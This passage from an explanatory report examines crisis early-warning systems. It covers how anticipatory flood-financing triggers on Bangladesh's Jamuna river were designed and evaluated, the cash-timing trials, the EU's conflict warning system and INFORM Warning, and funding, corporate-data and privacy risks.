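The IMF and the Financial Stability Board present the findings of their Early Warning Exercise in private to avoid causing a panic. *Anticipating the Next Crisis* (Ghosh, Ostry and Tamirisa, 2009), an article by three IMF economists published as the exercise was taking shape, recommended giving sensitive messages to policymakers confidentially and publishing the rest. But secrecy also means that outsiders cannot count the exercise's hits and false alarms, and that ministers can ignore a warning without voters finding out.

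Warnings are tempting to ignore because prevention is unpopular. Homeowners like rising house prices, and banks dislike holding more capital. Ghosh and colleagues therefore thought a warning should explain how a shock would spread from one market to another and set out the policy options with their costs. They note that many commentators saw American house prices rising before 2008. Few understood how losses on risky mortgages could bring down lightly regulated investment banks, so there was little pressure to act.

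The Financial Bubble Experiment sealed its forecasts, so outsiders could check their accuracy later but not use them in time. FEWS NET and VIEWS publish maps that outsiders can both check and use. These forecasts are also less likely to be self-fulfilling, since publishing a drought forecast does not affect rainfall. A drought map could still lead traders to hoard grain, though, and governments often resent what such maps show. The Federal Reserve's public report is a compromise, describing weaknesses in whole markets without predicting which bank will fail.

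The people who control publication can also weaken a system that detects threats well, as managers in Canada did when they began requiring approval for each GPHIN alert.

### When a warning works

A warning that helps prevent a crisis looks like a false alarm afterwards. Bressan (2024), reviewing the EU's conflict early-warning system in *The Power and Limits of Data for Peace*, describes how, if no crisis follows, people doubt that one was ever coming, and the officials who spent money on preventing it get no credit.

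Acting on warnings can lower a system's measured precision, as an invented example shows. A system issues 40 warnings, and without any action a crisis would follow 20 of them. Officials act on 20 warnings chosen at random and prevent 60 per cent of the crises that would have followed. Ten crises then follow the 20 ignored warnings, and four follow the 20 that officials acted on. Measured precision is 14 out of 40, or 35 per cent, although without action it would have been 50 per cent. Because the choice was random, an evaluator can recover the true figure from the ignored warnings alone, and can measure the effect of acting by comparing the two groups.

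Officials tend to act on the warnings they find most convincing, rather than on a random selection. The warnings they don't act on, which serve as the comparison, therefore tend to be weaker, and this makes the system look worse than it is. One remedy is to publish two forecasts, one assuming that nobody acts and one assuming a stated response, and to score the one whose assumption turned out to be true. FEWS NET publishes only the second kind, a forecast that includes the aid it expects.

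Evaluation is much easier when the action cannot affect what is being forecast. Giving villagers cash does not change the height of a river, so evaluators can check a flood forecast against the water level and judge the aid separately, by comparing villages that received it early with villages that received it late.

### How often would you accept acting in vain?

Aid agencies have built schemes in which a forecast automatically releases money. They agree beforehand which forecast to use, what level triggers payment, what actions to take and where the money will come from. Practitioners call this anticipatory action, or forecast-based financing.

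*Action-based flood forecasting for triggering humanitarian action* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2016) explains how the designers of an early scheme in north-eastern Uganda set its threshold. They asked disaster managers from the Uganda Red Cross how many times out of ten they would accept acting before a flood that never came. For handing out water purification tablets, digging drainage trenches and moving food to high ground, the managers agreed on about half the time. The plan left out evacuation because about a quarter of the managers would not accept even one evacuation in vain.

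The designers also changed what counts as a hit. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues count a flood at any time during the "action lifetime", the period in which the help still protects people. A 30-day supply of chlorine tablets protects a family for 30 days, and a drainage trench lasts about 90 days. If a flood is forecast for Monday and comes on Saturday, it still counts as a hit because the protection is still in place. The window is based on how long the help lasts, so it isn't a way to improve the score after seeing the results. Using this window also stops the scheme from paying for a second set of trenches while the first is still usable.

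### A trigger on the Jamuna river

The most thoroughly studied scheme covers the Jamuna floodplain in Bangladesh. The UN's Central Emergency Response Fund (CERF) funds the scheme, which has two stages. *Flood 2020, Trigger Analysis Bangladesh* (Hassan, 2021) gives the rules of the first version.

| Stage | Forecast | Condition at the Bahadurabad gauge | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readiness | GloFAS, a global flood model, 10 days ahead | Over 50% chance that the flow will exceed 100,000 cubic metres a second for three days, about a one-in-five-year flood | CERF approves the money and agencies prepare |
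| Action | Bangladesh's own flood forecasting centre, 5 days ahead | Water 0.85 metres above the official danger level | Agencies hand out cash and supplies |

When the river is a metre above the danger level, it reaches the floor of a typical house and families have to leave. The five-day forecast is usually off by 15 to 30 centimetres, so the designers set the threshold 15 centimetres lower, at 0.85 metres, accepting more false alarms to miss fewer floods.

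They also ran a backtest on the years since 1987. GloFAS would have given five readiness alerts, and the river reached the action level after two of them, in 1988 and 2019. It also reached that level without a readiness alert in 2013, 2016 and 2017, so precision and hit rate were both 40 per cent. Both rates are poor, but the first stage commits agencies mainly to preparations, and they can still act on the second trigger alone if the first one fails.

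The GloFAS forecast crossed the readiness threshold on Saturday 4 July 2020. The river was steady, and the national forecast showed it falling over the next five days, so a committee might well have decided to wait. But under the rules, a monitoring team led by the Bangladesh Red Crescent only had to confirm that the forecast met the condition, and the approval letters already existed. CERF allocated the money within four hours. The amount was $5.2 million, according to the Centre for Humanitarian Data, a UN office that helped to test the triggers.

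The second trigger followed on 11 July. The river passed the threshold on 14 July, a day earlier than forecast, and the World Food Programme (WFP) sent the first cash that day. The flood peaked on 16 July. In the previous year's flood, cash paid for by CERF had arrived 100 days after the peak.

Fixed thresholds have their own problems. A smaller flood wave had already crossed the threshold on 29 June 2020, but people whose houses it flooded received no payout because it stayed above that level for only 39 hours and the scheme required a forecast of three days. The river also crossed the threshold in four of the five years from 2016 to 2020, although the designers had based it on a flood expected once in ten years. At that rate, a fund that set aside enough for one payout a decade would soon run out. Hassan suspects that climate change or silt in the riverbed explains the frequent crossings.

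When funding depends on a number, people also have a reason to influence it. Helbing and Balietti list Goodhart's law among the regularities of social life. It holds that a statistical pattern tends to break down once people use it for control. The Jamuna trigger is harder to manipulate than a hunger survey, but forecasters at the national centre still enter some of the upstream river data by judgement.

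### Did the early cash help?

WFP sent 4,500 taka, about two weeks' food spending, to 23,434 poor households in July 2020. *The Importance of Being Early?* (Pople, Hill and colleagues, 2026) compares them with households on the same lists that got no cash because their bKash mobile-money accounts were inactive or wrongly recorded. Three months later, children in the households that got cash were 5 per cent more likely to have eaten at least three meals the day before, and adults reported 18.7 per cent higher life satisfaction. These households had also been more likely to move people and animals to safety before the flood.

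The study was not randomised, and people who let an account lapse may differ in other ways from people who keep one active. The comparison group also received nothing in those three months, so the study mostly shows that cash helps flooded families and cannot show how much of the benefit came from sending it early.

*Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025) later tested this by randomly dividing 300 Bangladeshi villages into three groups before the 2024 flood season. Every household was to get 5,000 taka, about $41. The first group got it two days before the flood peaked, the second about a month after the peak and the third about two months after. A parallel trial in 138 Nepali villages in 2022 compared giving cash a few days after the flood peak with giving the same sum six weeks after it.

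In the first weeks, the early groups in the two countries scored 2.4 per cent higher on a measure of how often they ate different kinds of food, and 6.8 per cent lower on a measure of coping strategies such as cutting back on meals. They also had fewer symptoms of anxiety and depression, and in Bangladesh they had borrowed $9 less. Once the second group had its money, most of the differences disappeared, but the early group did not fall behind. For the same money, paying sooner therefore brought a real but modest gain, a somewhat better few weeks at the worst time of the year.

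Neither trial measured what is wasted when aid goes out and no flood follows, because floods came in both countries. WFP had also chosen the recipients in every group beforehand, so the trials did not test whether waiting improves targeting. An agency that waits can see whose homes have flooded, and WFP acknowledges that helping people before an extreme event can make its targeting less accurate.

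Suppose, using invented numbers, that cash is worth 100 to a flooded family if it comes late and 130 if it comes early. Cash sent to a place that stays dry is worth 50, because the people there are poor but others need it more. Money held back for another emergency keeps its value of 100. Acting early is then better than waiting only if a flood follows at least 63 per cent of the time. The trials help to estimate the value of early cash to flooded families, but not the value of cash sent to places that stay dry.

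The scheme has grown since the pilot. South Asia Times' *Early Warning* reports that in 2024 CERF allocated $6.2 million within 16 minutes of the alert, and the Financial Protection Forum's *From Inception to Impact* (2025) puts the number of people reached at 478,140. The UN's humanitarian office, OCHA, now has a similar scheme for cyclones. OCHA explains that under this scheme the fund pays the full amount at the readiness stage, but agencies may spend it only on preparations until the second trigger.

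Smaller Red Cross schemes have a mixed record. *Pilot phase Review* (2025) covers the simplified plans that the International Federation of Red Cross and Red Crescent Societies (IFRC) introduced in 2022. By June 2025 five of them had been activated. The expected cold wave in Kazakhstan, floods in Nigeria and heatwave in Greece occurred, but the floods expected in Nepal and Djibouti did not. The Ugandan managers would have tolerated three out of five. But in two of the three successes the money moved much closer to the event than planned, so agencies missed chances to protect people. Approving a plan also took 205 days on average, so a country that starts writing one when the rains are late will not have it in time.

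### The EU's warnings and INFORM Warning

The EU has run a conflict early-warning system since 2012. Each year a statistical model, the Global Conflict Risk Index, ranks countries by their risk of violence over the next one to four years, using data such as income inequality, infant mortality and past conflict. Diplomats and intelligence analysts add information missing from the model, such as a new military alliance. Senior managers then receive a list of 20 countries and choose ten as priorities. Specialists study each of the ten, and the EU monitors them for about two years.

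Bressan thinks highly of the analysis. The model's developers deliberately preferred false alarms to underestimating a risk, and the annual cycle makes diplomats think about prevention when the news is focused elsewhere. The follow-up is weaker. EU delegations in the priority countries have to report what they have done, but they usually get no extra money and are not required to follow the recommendations.

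Spending has tended to follow the violence instead. The EU increased crisis prevention in Georgia only after war broke out in 2008, and it made no serious effort at prevention in Mali before the 2012 crisis. In Burkina Faso, its investment began to rise only in 2016. These comparisons rely on warnings published by others, because the EU does not publish its list of priority countries. Keeping the list secret probably helps the EU avoid quarrels with the governments on it, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether money follows the warnings.

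Bressan recommends copying the humanitarian agencies' practice of agreeing plans and funds in advance. This would be harder for civil war than for floods. Anyone can read a river gauge, and a family knows how to use cash five days before a flood. Civil war has no comparable gauge, and jobs programmes or mediation may take years to have any effect. A modest version seems feasible, though. The EU could set aside a sum for every country that makes the final ten, so that being chosen would at least change a budget.

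INFORM Warning, which the UN Development Programme (UNDP) presented in July 2026, is a newer attempt to connect analysis with decisions. According to UNDP's *Getting ahead of the crisis curve* (2026), it forecasts how risks from conflict, disasters and economic stress will develop over the next 12 months. It builds on two existing indices, which measure countries' underlying risk and the severity of current crises. A task force of humanitarian agencies developed it, and the European Commission funds it. Anyone can use the results, and partners are meant to use them in their own planning.

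UNDP gives no hit rate or false alarm rate for the system, which is understandable because the forecasts are less than 12 months old. It also has the same gap as the EU's system, in that a rise in a country's risk does not trigger any funding.

### Funders, companies and personal data

An observatory can also shut down because its funder stops paying, as FEWS NET did in 2025. INFORM Warning depends on the European Commission much as FEWS NET depends on the US government. Bangladesh's flood centre lacks the staff and computers to regularly produce the flood-depth maps that agencies need to decide which villages to help.

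Private companies can withdraw a service or its data at any time, as Google did when it closed the Flu Trends website. In 2023 Twitter, one of the sources behind the EMBERS protest forecasts, ended the free access researchers had relied on. The Bangladeshi scheme depends on companies too. WFP reached 38,000 households by phone in 2020 but could pay only those with a working account at bKash, the one mobile-money company it had contracted. Some sources are still available but getting worse. Participants at a Berlin conference in September 2025 worried about the decline of local journalism and noise from AI-generated text, according to the Center for Crisis Early Warning's *Symposium On Crisis Early Warning* (2025).

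Many of the most useful data are personal. The flood scheme alone has registered 500,000 Bangladeshi households in advance so that it can pay them quickly. In 2010, Helbing and Balietti argued that researchers should protect confidential information about people, groups and companies, and prevent third parties from abusing it. They wanted sensitive government data to stay unpublished, but said specially authorised teams could prepare substitute versions for research. They also wanted companies to release their data after two to five years of exclusive use. That delay would make the data much more useful to historians of crises than to early-warning systems, which need current data.

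Removing names does not make such data anonymous. In 2013 Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues studied the phone records of 1.5 million people and found that four places and times were enough to single out 95 per cent of them. Combining the records into district totals protects people much better, but it hides the small local changes that an outbreak detector is meant to find.

In December 2021 newspapers reported that the Public Health Agency of Canada had used location data from 33 million mobile devices to see how people's movements changed during the pandemic. One of its suppliers was BlueDot, which had warned its customers about the Wuhan outbreak. Opposition politicians accused the government of secretly tracking citizens, and the agency replied that the data it received had no identifying details. In 2022 a parliamentary committee recommended that the government tell people about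 such programmes and let them opt out. The Privacy Commissioner decided in 2023 that the agency had not broken the law, because the data did not count as personal information.
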